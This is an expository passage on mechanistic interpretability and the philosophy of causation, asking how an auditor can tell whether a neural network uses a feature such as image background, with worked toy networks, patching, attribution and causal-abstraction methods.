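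Makelov and colleagues raised the most discussed case in 2023. It concerns subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or a few chosen directions. To illustrate the problem, suppose an activation has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. The first equals the background, $p = g$, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every real photograph, but later layers would respond if it changed, because the score is $s = b + 4q$. On real photographs the score is just $b$, so the network ignores the background.

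Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a photograph with water, where the activation is $(1, 0)$, into one with land, where it is $(-1, 0)$:

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1).$$

The patch moved $q$ from 0 to 1 and raised the score by 4, enough to make the network classify a landbird as a waterbird. The direction varies with the background and patching it changes the answer, so the network appears to use the background through this direction. However, patching both coordinates at once would have left the score unchanged.

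Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the formal definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitively right explanations can also meet it. They also argued that the illusions reported in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They did not deny that such directions can exist, so the disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about how often the problem arises in ordinary networks.

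Liu and Chen (2026) provide evidence on the second point in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test sentence, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. They then trained a search procedure to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model give the donor's answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways were of the kinds that push individual neurons outside their usual range, between 81% and 100% of the procedure's successes ran mostly through them. Checking whether the patched activation looked natural did not help, because on this task patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie *closer* to natural activations than other successful patches did, by two common measures of distance.

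In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their usual range. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, with about 30% of its successful patches on verb agreement at the last word looking suspicious when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the feature. These results favour Wu and colleagues' view of how common the problem is, but they are not decisive, because the check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is abnormal. An auditor mainly risks a false alarm, in which a network that has stopped using a feature still appears to use it.

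### Attribution as an approximation

Patching every neuron of a large model separately takes a great many runs. Attribution offers a shortcut. If $y$ is the output and a patch would change an activation from $a$ to $a'$, then to first order

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}.$$

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the network's activations. In the invented bird network with $s = b + 2g$, the estimate for changing land to water is $(1 - (-1)) \times 2 = 4$, which is exact because the score is linear. Multiplying the gradient by the activation instead estimates, with the sign reversed, the effect of setting the activation to zero, which is an arbitrary replacement value.

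The estimate fails when the gradient changes between $a$ and $a'$. Many networks contain neurons that compute $y = \max(0, a)$. At $a = -1$ the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of moving to $a' = 3$ is 0, although the true effect is 3. For a move from $a = 1$ to $a' = -3$, the estimate is −4 and the true effect is −1. The first error is worse for a claim that a network doesn't use a component, because a component that is inactive on the original input gets a score of zero even if it would have a large effect after the change. Yao and colleagues used a refined gradient score only to pick candidate neurons, then tested the candidates by ablation and patching.

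Other attribution methods use more than the gradient at a single point. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image. SHAP averages the effect of including a feature over many combinations of the others. Both are *complete*, meaning that the scores of all features add up to the difference between the output and its average on the baseline. Both are also *linear*, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

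Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties can make the scores useless for judging how a network depends on a feature near a given input. For example, suppose a network's only input is the brightness of a watermark, with the baseline at 0 and the image under study at 1. Any complete method must give the score $f(1) - f(0)$. If the output rises from 0 to 1 by the time brightness reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, the score is 1, although small changes around the actual image don't affect the output. If the output instead rises to 1 and then falls steeply to 0 as brightness reaches 1, the score is 0, although small changes around the actual image affect the output strongly.

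The general theorem concerns anyone who uses such a score to decide between two hypotheses about a network's behaviour near an input, for instance that the output ignores a feature or that it depends on it. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of detecting dependence when it exists, and specificity the worst-case probability of reporting none when there is none. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

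and a coin flip already achieves 1. The proof constructs two networks that behave differently near the input but receive the same score, by adjusting their behaviour further away. It needs a class of networks rich enough to allow such adjustments, which ordinary neural networks are, and a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood of interest.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks avoid the worst case, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

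The theorems leave several options open. For linear models, these methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient answers the question perfectly. For larger ones, an auditor can change the feature repeatedly and look at the output. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the auditor wants to detect any effect of size $\varepsilon$ as the feature varies over a range $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials can achieve a sensitivity of

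$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

without false alarms. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give 92%. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost of exceeding 90% at roughly 20,000 trials. This gives a claim of disuse something that an attribution score cannot: a stated probability that the test would have caught an effect of a stated size.

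### Idle on some inputs, active on others

Suppose an auditor tests the network with $s = b + 2g$ only on photographs with water. The background coordinate is always +1, so replacing it with its average, or with its value from another photograph in the set, changes nothing. The test would show no reliance on the background, even though the network relies on it heavily. A contrast between two inputs has the same limitation. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts.

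Varying the feature is not always enough, because a network may process it differently in different contexts. Finlayson and colleagues found that when a verb came straight after its subject, the indirect effects of GPT-2's most influential neurons kept growing towards the last layers. When even one adverb separated the two, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero in the uppermost ones. Testing only sentences like "The mother behind the cars approves" could therefore miss the role that neurons in the last layers play in processing the subject's number in sentences like "The athlete confuses". XLNet, another language model, did not show this difference.

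Other work finds both shared and specialised parts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate routes for verbs near to and far from their subjects, one of which works without attention. It also reports a single feature for the noun's number that had a strong effect in all four datasets. Yao and colleagues used sentences with a prepositional phrase to find their circuit of 18 neurons and one head. The circuit also accounted for most of the verb choice in sentences with relative clauses and in text from Wikipedia, but it failed when they appended an adverb. Testing for disuse therefore requires inputs that vary the surrounding text as well as the feature, since a small change in wording can make the network use another route.

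## Use as causing or doing a job, even when nothing depends on it

An auditor who changes a feature and sees no change in the output may still have found something the network uses. Philosophers of causation have long studied similar cases. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. The stones strike together, and either would have broken the bottle by itself. The break is overdetermined, so it doesn't depend on either throw alone, but it would be strange to conclude that neither stone broke the bottle.

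In a related case, one assassin shoots and kills the victim while a second stands ready to fire if the first does not. Again the death does not depend on the first assassin's shot, but here only one of the two possible causes acts. This is called preemption, in which one cause acts and thereby prevents another, which would have been enough, from acting.

Suppose a bird classifier has two detectors for water. Both might feed the score at once, or the second might become active only when the first fails, as some attention heads in language models do. Either way, ablating the first detector could leave the output unchanged. If use means making a difference to the output, the first detector was then not in use. It can still count as used under two other families of accounts, under one because it helped cause the output and under the other because it did a job in the computation.

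### Chains, sufficient conditions and processes

David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an effect need not depend directly on its cause. It is enough for a chain of events to connect them, with each event depending on the one before. On this account, the assassin's shot caused the death. Without the shot, the bullet would not have been in the air. The backup had stood down by the time the bullet was in flight, so if the bullet had then vanished, the victim would have lived.

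Chains of dependence do not help in the case of the two stones. If Suzy's stone had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would still have broken the bottle. This is true even if her stone lands just before his, though most people would then call hers the only cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically in 2000. The revised theory also counts influence on how or when an effect happens. By that standard, a background that shifts a classifier's score is a cause even if the label stays the same. The revision helps less when a second detector exactly compensates for any change in the first.

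Treating chains of dependence as causation can also count too many things as causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. On Lewis's 1973 theory, the boulder therefore caused the hiker's survival, even though the hiker would have been safe without it. Dependence is not transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

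In 1965, the philosopher J. L. Mackie defined a cause as an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Suzy's throw is insufficient on its own, because the stone must also be heavy enough and nothing must block it. Together these conditions are sufficient to break the bottle, but the others would not be sufficient without her throw. The whole set is unnecessary, since the bottle could have broken in another way. So Suzy's throw is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Billy's.

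*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a similar test from legal theory, which asks whether something is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Both tests have trouble with the backup assassin. If the backup is a good shot with a clear view, their readiness guarantees the death whether or not the first assassin fires. On a plain reading of the tests, that readiness is therefore a cause, even though the backup did nothing. A spare component that stayed inactive throughout would likewise count as used.

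No process leads from the backup to the death. Ned Hall argued in 2004 that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. One event produces another if a connected process runs from the first to the second. Suzy's stone helped produce the break even though the break did not depend on it. Conversely, if a guard stops a messenger from warning the victim, the death depends on the guard, but no process runs from the guard to the victim. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists later work by Beckers and Vennekens that builds a definition of causation from both relations.

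Production is harder to define inside a network than for stones. Mueller considers theories in which a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect, but leaves open what that quantity would be in a transformer. One possible substitute is what a component adds to the residual stream, because an auditor can often trace that addition to the final score without removing anything. But this works only for the last step, because if a later layer transforms the addition, the auditor has to decide how much of the result to credit to the earlier component.

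### The Halpern-Pearl test

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have tried since 2001 to capture such judgements with equations. A causal model lists some variables and gives a rule for computing each from the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified their earlier definitions. The modified version counts $X = x$ as an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

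1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ actually occurred.
2. For some set $W$ of other variables, holding $W$ at its actual values and changing $X$ to some other value $x'$ prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The last condition removes irrelevant extras. Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too. The second condition does most of the work. If $w$ stands for the actual values of $W$, it requires that

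$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi,$$

where the brackets contain the interventions and $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome does not occur.

To apply this to the assassins, let $F$ be 1 if the first assassin fires, $R$ be 1 if the backup is ready, $B$ be 1 if the backup fires, and $D$ be 1 if the victim dies. The backup fires if ready and the first does not, so $B = R(1-F)$, and the victim dies if either fires, so $D = \max(F,B)$. In the actual case, $F = R = 1$ and $B = 0$. Changing $F$ to 0 makes the backup fire, and the victim still dies. But if we hold $B$ at its actual value of 0 and change $F$ to 0, the victim lives, so the first assassin's shot is a cause. The backup's readiness is not a cause, because the first assassin's bullet kills the victim whatever we hold fixed.

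| Candidate | Outcome | Result of changing it alone | What to hold fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assassin's shot | Death | Victim still dies | Backup not firing | Cause |
| Backup's readiness | Death | Victim still dies | Nothing helps | Not a cause |
| Suzy's throw, stones land together | Broken bottle | Bottle still breaks | Nothing helps | Part of a cause |
| Suzy's throw, hers lands first | Broken bottle | Bottle still breaks | Billy's stone not hitting | Cause |
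| Boulder | Hiker's survival | Hiker still survives | Nothing helps | Not a cause |

When the stones hit the bottle at the same time, it stays whole only if neither stone is thrown, so the cause is the two throws together. Halpern calls each throw part of a cause, and suggests that people often mean such parts when they speak of "causes" in ordinary speech.

Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose we add variables for "only Suzy's stone hits", "only Billy's stone hits" and "both hit". If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern regards this as a strength of the definition, because including such variables indicates an interest in how the outcome came about. An auditor makes a similar choice when deciding whether to study neurons,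 attention heads or whole layers.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the modified definition to network predictions. An auditor can also apply it inside a network by patching one component while freezing others at their original activations. If the patch changes the output only when a backup is frozen, the component was a preempting cause. Measuring a direct effect is the case of this test in which all the other components are frozen.

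Showing that a component was *not* a cause is much harder. In a network with 100 attention heads, there are $2^{99}$ sets of other heads an auditor could hold fixed while testing one. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value was a cause is NP-complete, so an auditor can quickly check a proposed set, but no known method is fast in every case at finding such a set or showing that none exists.

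### Too many causes, or too few

Halpern discusses a counterexample from Christopher Hitchcock, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the assassin wouldn't have added the poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. The same test could count a feature as a cause of a network's output even if it reaches the output by two routes that always cancel.

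Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already responded to problems with an earlier version by adding a theory of what is normal. A later form of this reply requires the imagined situation to be at least as normal as the actual one. The possibility that an assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote contradicts the story, so we should ignore it.

Anyone who uses normality to exclude the bodyguard has to explain why it doesn't exclude the first assassin too. The verdict on the first assassin also relied on an odd situation, in which the backup is ready but neither assassin fires. The original definition could avoid this by supposing that no backup was present, which is quite normal, but the modified definition does not allow other variables to take values they did not actually have. For a network, one would also need to say which combinations of activations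 are normal, and patching often produces combinations that no real input does.

The modified definition can also count too few things as causes. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Julie is the only cause under the definition, because Bob would have lived if she had given him nothing, and Jane is not even part of a cause. But if the model only allows Julie to give half a dose or a full one, neither woman can save Bob by changing her action alone, since half a dose from each would still kill him. Changing both actions can save him, so Jane becomes part of the cause, even though both women did the same things as before.

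The same thing can happen with two components that feed a neuron which fires when its inputs total at least 1. Suppose the first contributes 1 and the second 0.5. If the auditor may set the first to 0, the first is a cause of the firing and the second is not. If the only replacement available for the first is 0.5, taken from another photograph, then both are parts of a cause. Whether the second component counts as part of a cause therefore depends on which values the auditor permits for the first. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count anything that contributes to the outcome, however little, as a cause. Halpern suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame for a similar case in which two companies pollute a river.

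### What single-component tests miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller discusses these problems in interpretability research. He argues that methods that test one component at a time miss redundant causes and make causal chains hard to interpret.

Redundancy can hide an effect even when a network's outputs are continuous, unlike the events in these puzzles, which either happen or don't. Suppose two neurons, each with activation 1, feed a third whose activation is $\sigma(4a_1 + 4a_2 - 2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which levels off at 1. With both inputs present, the third neuron's activation is 0.998. Removing either input lowers it by about 0.12, to 0.881, while removing both lowers it by about 0.88, to 0.119. Researchers who build circuits usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold. If they ablated these two neurons one at a time and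 used a threshold of 0.2, they would discard both.

Another objection is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller replies that networks may encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be systematic. This is especially serious for a claim that a network has stopped using a feature, because the test is most likely to miss features with several copies.

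It is less clear how often this happens in large models. Researchers can often remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance. This supports the argument because it suggests a good deal of redundancy. But Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

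An example of the problem with chains comes from Marks and colleagues (2024), who studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in an attention layer that promoted the next item in a sequence, but their circuit contained nothing that fed into that feature. Their search kept only features with enough effect on the final prediction, so the circuit didn't show how the model recognised a sequence.

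Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on the succession feature's activation instead of on the predicted word. This revealed a series of earlier features. Some in the first layer responded to particular numbers, some in the second to lists of numbers in any order, and some in the third to increasing sequences. A parallel route went from features for commas to features for commas inside lists of numbers. These features did not affect the predicted word enough to be included by the original standard, but they help explain the activation of the succession feature, which was included.

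Including every such local effect would make circuits enormous. The new search also found features for citations containing a number, which may reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some local causes, testing them on varied data, and treating each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects. A longer chain supports a claim about the output only under extra conditions. For example, it is enough if the first component can put the middle one into each of its possible states and every path to the output passes through the middle one. Single neurons and attention heads rarely meet these conditions, because other components also influence them and other paths bypass them.

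Even so, Mueller doesn't recommend abandoning counterfactual tests, which are much easier to run on networks than on most other systems. Researchers could build small networks with overdetermination and preemption to check methods for finding redundant causes, such as patching components in groups.

### A part in an algorithm

A component can cause changes in the output without doing anything that helps explain how the network works. On the role account, a network uses a feature if something inside it plays the part of that feature in an algorithm the network carries out. The theory of causal abstraction makes "carries out" precise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, align each variable of the algorithm with a group of the network's neurons, and translate the activations of that group into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network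 if intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $i$ an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ its counterpart in the algorithm, and $\tau$ the translation.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers correctly. Suppose we think it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum $S$ and then adds the third, and we suspect that one of its three internal states, L3, holds $S$. On the input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm computes $S = 4$ and returns 9. On [4, 5, 6], it computes $S = 9$ and returns 15. If we rerun it on [1, 3, 5] but replace $S$ with the 9 computed from the second input, it returns $9 + 5 = 14$.

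We then do the same to the network, copying L3's activation from its run on [4, 5, 6] into its run on [1, 3, 5]. This is activation patching, which researchers in this tradition call an interchange intervention. If the network returns 14, we have some evidence that L3 plays the part of $S$. An algorithm that adds the last two numbers first has an intermediate sum of 11 on [4, 5, 6], so the same intervention would return $1 + 11 = 12$. The two algorithms give the same output on every ordinary input, and we could not distinguish them by checking only whether patching L3 has an effect.

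One success could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A network can solve a task perfectly and still score low on this measure for a particular algorithm. If interventions on another state, L2, never affect the output, L2 plays no causal role.

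Having a role requires the right pattern of effects across many interventions, so a component can have a role even when changing it alone does nothing. Suppose an algorithm answers "water" if either of two detectors is active. When both are active, changing one leaves the answer the same, but changing both changes it. A network that responds to these interventions in the same way uses each detector, even on photographs where changing only one makes no difference.

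A component can be useful even if it corresponds to no variable in the algorithm used to describe the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm first compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. Neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to the two comparisons. Neurons in the next layer correspond to no variable, but every signal to the output passes through them. An auditor who looked only at the algorithm could wrongly conclude that this layer does nothing.

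Trained networks are usually less neatly organized. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an earlier search for the same algorithm in a network that had learned the task. The researchers found no match when they treated groups of neurons as the variables, but they found one after rotating the activation space so that the variables could be directions spread over many neurons.

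### When every algorithm fits

Allowing such recodings is a problem because there may be no limit to them. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, if any recoding is allowed, a network that solves a task implements *every* algorithm for that task. The theorem requires only that the network be large enough and that its layers roughly preserve information.

The invented bird network shows how this can happen. Take the version that ignores the background. Its last activation holds the bird coordinate $b$ and the background coordinate $g$, and its score is $s = b$. Now describe the same activation with two new coordinates, $u = bg$ and $v = g$. As long as $g$ is +1 or −1 no information is lost, because $b = uv$. The score becomes

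$$s = uv.$$

In this description, the same unchanged network computes whether the bird matches the background and combines the result with the background to identify the bird. Changing $v$ while holding $u$ fixed forces the bird coordinate to change as well, so the answer reverses and the background appears essential. We could describe the network this way using any other two-valued feature in the activation, so none of them would count as unused.

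One fix is to permit only linear recodings, such as rotations. This excludes the example, because the product $bg$ is not linear. But the restriction also assumes that networks represent features linearly, and Csordás and colleagues (2024) found small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols nonlinearly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to accept that the network implements both algorithms and ask which explains it better. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs. If the landscape is replaced with plain grey, so that $g = 0$, then $u$ and $v$ are both 0 and the recoded algorithm predicts a score of 0. The network still returns +1 or −1, as the simpler algorithm predicts. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear recodings helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. Sutter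 and colleagues proved that the contrived recodings exist but had great difficulty finding them in practice.

More than one algorithm may still predict a network's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether mechanistic explanations need to be unique, and suggests stating what an explanation is for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, similarly doubt that a network has one true decomposition, since biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on their purpose. Choosing a description to suit a purpose is reasonable for explanation in general, but it makes claims of disuse easier to abuse. A company could choose a description of its résumé screener that leaves out the applicant's sex. To guard against this, an auditor can require that the description predict the screener's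 behaviour on new applicants, including pairs that differ only in sex.

### A consumer and a job

Philosophers who study representation instead start by asking what makes an internal state stand for something outside the system. Williams and colleagues define a representation as a component whose function is to encode information about external things and thereby drive appropriate behaviour, so carrying the information is not enough. Nicholas Shea (2018) and Rosa Cao (2022) both emphasise how later processes use the state. Writers in this tradition often call these processes consumers.

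The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into three criteria for networks in 2023. For an activation to represent a feature, it must carry information about the feature, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the feature. A detector in the bird classifier could meet all three. It responds differently to water and land, later layers use it to choose a label, and a blue wall might set it off. Saying that the network mistook the wall for water would then help explain why it labeled a landbird a waterbird.

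The third criterion is controversial. Harding, like Shea, includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, arguing that neither explains anything by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, at least in a general theory. But a task-relative definition is useful for an audit. A language model may need an applicant's sex to choose the right pronoun in a letter, and the auditor wants to know whether it also uses the applicant's sex to rank candidates.

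Harding's second criterion seems circular because it explains representation in terms of use. In practice, researchers test it by intervening, which brings back the earlier difficulties. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that nullspace projection cannot separate the feature an auditor has in mind from others that vary with it. If the projection changes the network's answers, the consumer may have relied on one of those other features. And if a second copy of the feature makes up for the loss, the answer will not change even though the consumer relied on the first. An auditor can partly avoid this by measuring the consumer's response instead of the network's answer, as Mueller did with the succession feature.

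A consumer can respond to something without having the job of processing it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound that a doctor can use, but making the sound is not its function. Many philosophers hold that an organ's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. Shea extends this idea to learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that functions can come from learning or design, provided that internal states play reliable roles in successful behaviour.

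Training therefore provides one standard for what a feature's job is, but an auditor may want a different one. In the bird photographs, the background usually predicted the label, so training rewarded a network for detecting water. By this standard, the water detector's job is to help choose the label, even though the task was to recognise birds. Oddly, if someone typed in exactly the same weights by chance, without any training, the new network would behave identically, but its detector would not have that job because it would have no training history.

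The difference matters most after retraining. Suppose the water detector still responds to water, but no later layer now reads it. It still has the function of informing the label if we judge by its original training, but not if we judge by its current consumers. An auditor asking whether the network has stopped using the background should look for current consumers, since the detector's history would be the same whether or not anything still read it.

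## Copies, cancellation and unread features

Three invented networks, small enough to work out by hand, show where accounts of what it means to use a feature differ. Each network takes a photograph and returns a score $y$. The feature $s$ is 1 if the photograph's background is water and 0 if it is land. The activations of two units are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the constant $c$ is the part of the score that doesn't depend on the background.

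$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Copies:} &\quad h_1 = h_2 = s, & y &= \min(1,\ h_1 + h_2)\\
\text{Unread:} &\quad h_1 = s, & y &= c\\
\text{Cancelling:} &\quad h_1 = h_2 = s, & y &= c + h_1 - h_2
\end{aligned}$$

In Copies, both units detect water, and either is enough to raise the score to its maximum of 1. In Unread, one unit detects water but no later layer reads it. In Cancelling, the output adds one water detector and subtracts the other, so together they contribute nothing. For a photograph with water, the usual tools give these results:

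| Test or score | Copies | Unread | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in $y$ from setting $s$ to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from zeroing $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Change from zeroing $h_2$ | 0 | no second unit | +1 |
| Change from zeroing both | −1 | no second unit | 0 |
| Gradient along each unit | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Shapley values, from zero | ½ and ½ | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | ½ and ½ | 0 | 1 and −1 |

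The gradients in Copies are zero because the score has already reached its maximum, so a small change in either unit doesn't affect it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses essentially this network to show that gradients and one-at-a-time changes can both fail at once.

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, come from game theory, where they divide a group's payoff among its players (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). Here the players are the units, and a unit outside the group has activation zero. In Copies, $h_1$ adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if $h_2$ is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, ½.

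For integrated gradients, the path raises both units together from zero to their actual values. The gradient is 1 until each unit reaches 0.5 and 0 from then on:

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_1}\,d\alpha = \int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha = \tfrac12.$$

The equal split depends on the path. Raising $h_1$ fully before changing $h_2$ would give $h_1$ a score of 1 and $h_2$ a score of 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, prove that the straight-line path is the only one that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores.

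### What each account implies

| Does the network use $s$? | Copies | Unread | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information carried | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference made to the output | Yes | No | No |
| Causation without difference-making | Yes, and each unit is part of a cause | No | Yes |
| Role in the computation | Yes | No | Depends on the algorithm chosen |

An unread feature is the easiest case, since only the information account counts the background as used. But some importance scores would also count it as used, because they measure how well a feature predicts the label instead of how it affects the network. Suppose the bird and the background always match in the data, and the network reads only the bird. Either property predicts the label perfectly, so a Shapley value based on predictive power gives each half the credit. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable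 Importance Measures* (2025) notes that a feature gets no credit under this method only if it is independent of both the label and all the other features.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two purposes for feature importance scores. A scientist looking for genes related to a disease wants to find every gene that predicts it, while an engineer wants to know which genes a particular model relies on. An auditor checking whether a model has stopped using a feature needs the same kind of information as the engineer, and should avoid scores designed for the scientist.

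Cancellation is a harder case. Changing the background never changes the score, so none of the network's decisions depend on it. Yet the Halpern-Pearl definition counts the water as a cause of the score, because holding $h_2$ at 1 while changing $s$ to 0 lowers the score to $c - 1$. Under the role account, the algorithm "return $c$" predicts the output for every photograph and gives the background no role. However, it does not predict the effect of ablating a unit, and an algorithm that does would need both detectors.

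For an audit of the network as it stands, the difference-making account gives the better answer here, which is that the network does not use the background. But if an engineer later deletes $h_1$ to make the network smaller, the score becomes $c - s$, and the background affects it again.

### How adding a copy looks like disuse

Suppose a network has a single water detector, with $h_1 = s$ and $y = h_1$. Zeroing it on a photograph with water changes the score by 1. Further training adds a second detector and limits the score to 1, which turns the network into Copies. Every photograph gets the same score as before, since $\min(1, 2s) = s$ when $s$ is 0 or 1. But on a photograph with water, the effect of zeroing the original detector has fallen from 1 to 0, and so has its gradient.

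The network relies on the background exactly as much as before, but an auditor who compared the two versions by ablating single units would conclude that it had stopped using the background. Conversely, if training removed one of the copies, the effect of ablating the other would rise from 0 to 1, and the network would seem to have started using a feature it had relied on all along.

Shapley values reduce this problem but don't remove it. With $k$ copies, only the first to join a group adds anything, so each copy's value is $1/k$. Six copies would score about 0.17 each, and an auditor who dismissed everything below 0.2 would dismiss all six.

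Catav and colleagues give an example with input features instead of internal units. The label is 1 when $f_1$ is true and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is true. The Shapley values are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three duplicates of $f_1$ lowers its value to 0.15 and raises $f_2$ and $f_3$ to 0.18 each, so the most informative feature now ranks last. The four identical features still total about 0.6, but an auditor has to know they are identical to add them up.

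### The replacement value can hide both copies

The results for Copies also depend on the value that replaces an activation. If water and land are equally common, each unit's average activation is 0.5. Replacing one copy with its average leaves the score at 1 for water, because $\min(1, 0.5 + 1) = 1$. For land, the same replacement raises the score from 0 to 0.5.

Ablating both copies together may not help. Replacing each copy with its average of 0.5 leaves the score for a water photograph at $\min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1$, but raises the score for a land photograph from 0 to 1. Replacing each copy with zero changes the score for water but not for land. An auditor therefore needs to test photographs with each background, or patch in activations from the opposite background.

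Attribution from a baseline has the same weakness. For a land photograph, both units are at zero, so Shapley values and integrated gradients from a zero baseline are also zero, even though setting either unit to 1 would raise the score to 1. If the baseline is the average activation, both methods give zero for a water photograph. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that integrating along a path reduces the problem of flat gradients, but the result still depends on the baseline and the path.

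Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that ablation can do: deletion, which removes information that later layers need, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. For example, the average value 0.5 can act as partial evidence of water in a photograph of land. To minimise spoofing, they replace a component with whichever constant harms the model least. On a task in which the language model GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, the median component's damage under this method was 11.1% of its damage under zero ablation and 33.0% of its damage under average ablation. Much of the damage that the standard methods measured on this task therefore came from the replacement value.

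A better constant doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, however. For one unit in Copies, the best constant is 0, and replacing the unit with it adds no error on any photograph. This shows that the network could do without that unit, but not that it could do without the feature. For both units together, the best constants add up to 0.5 and give a mean squared error of 0.25. Replacing both units with zeros or with their averages gives a mean squared error of 0.5.

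### Redundancy in trained networks

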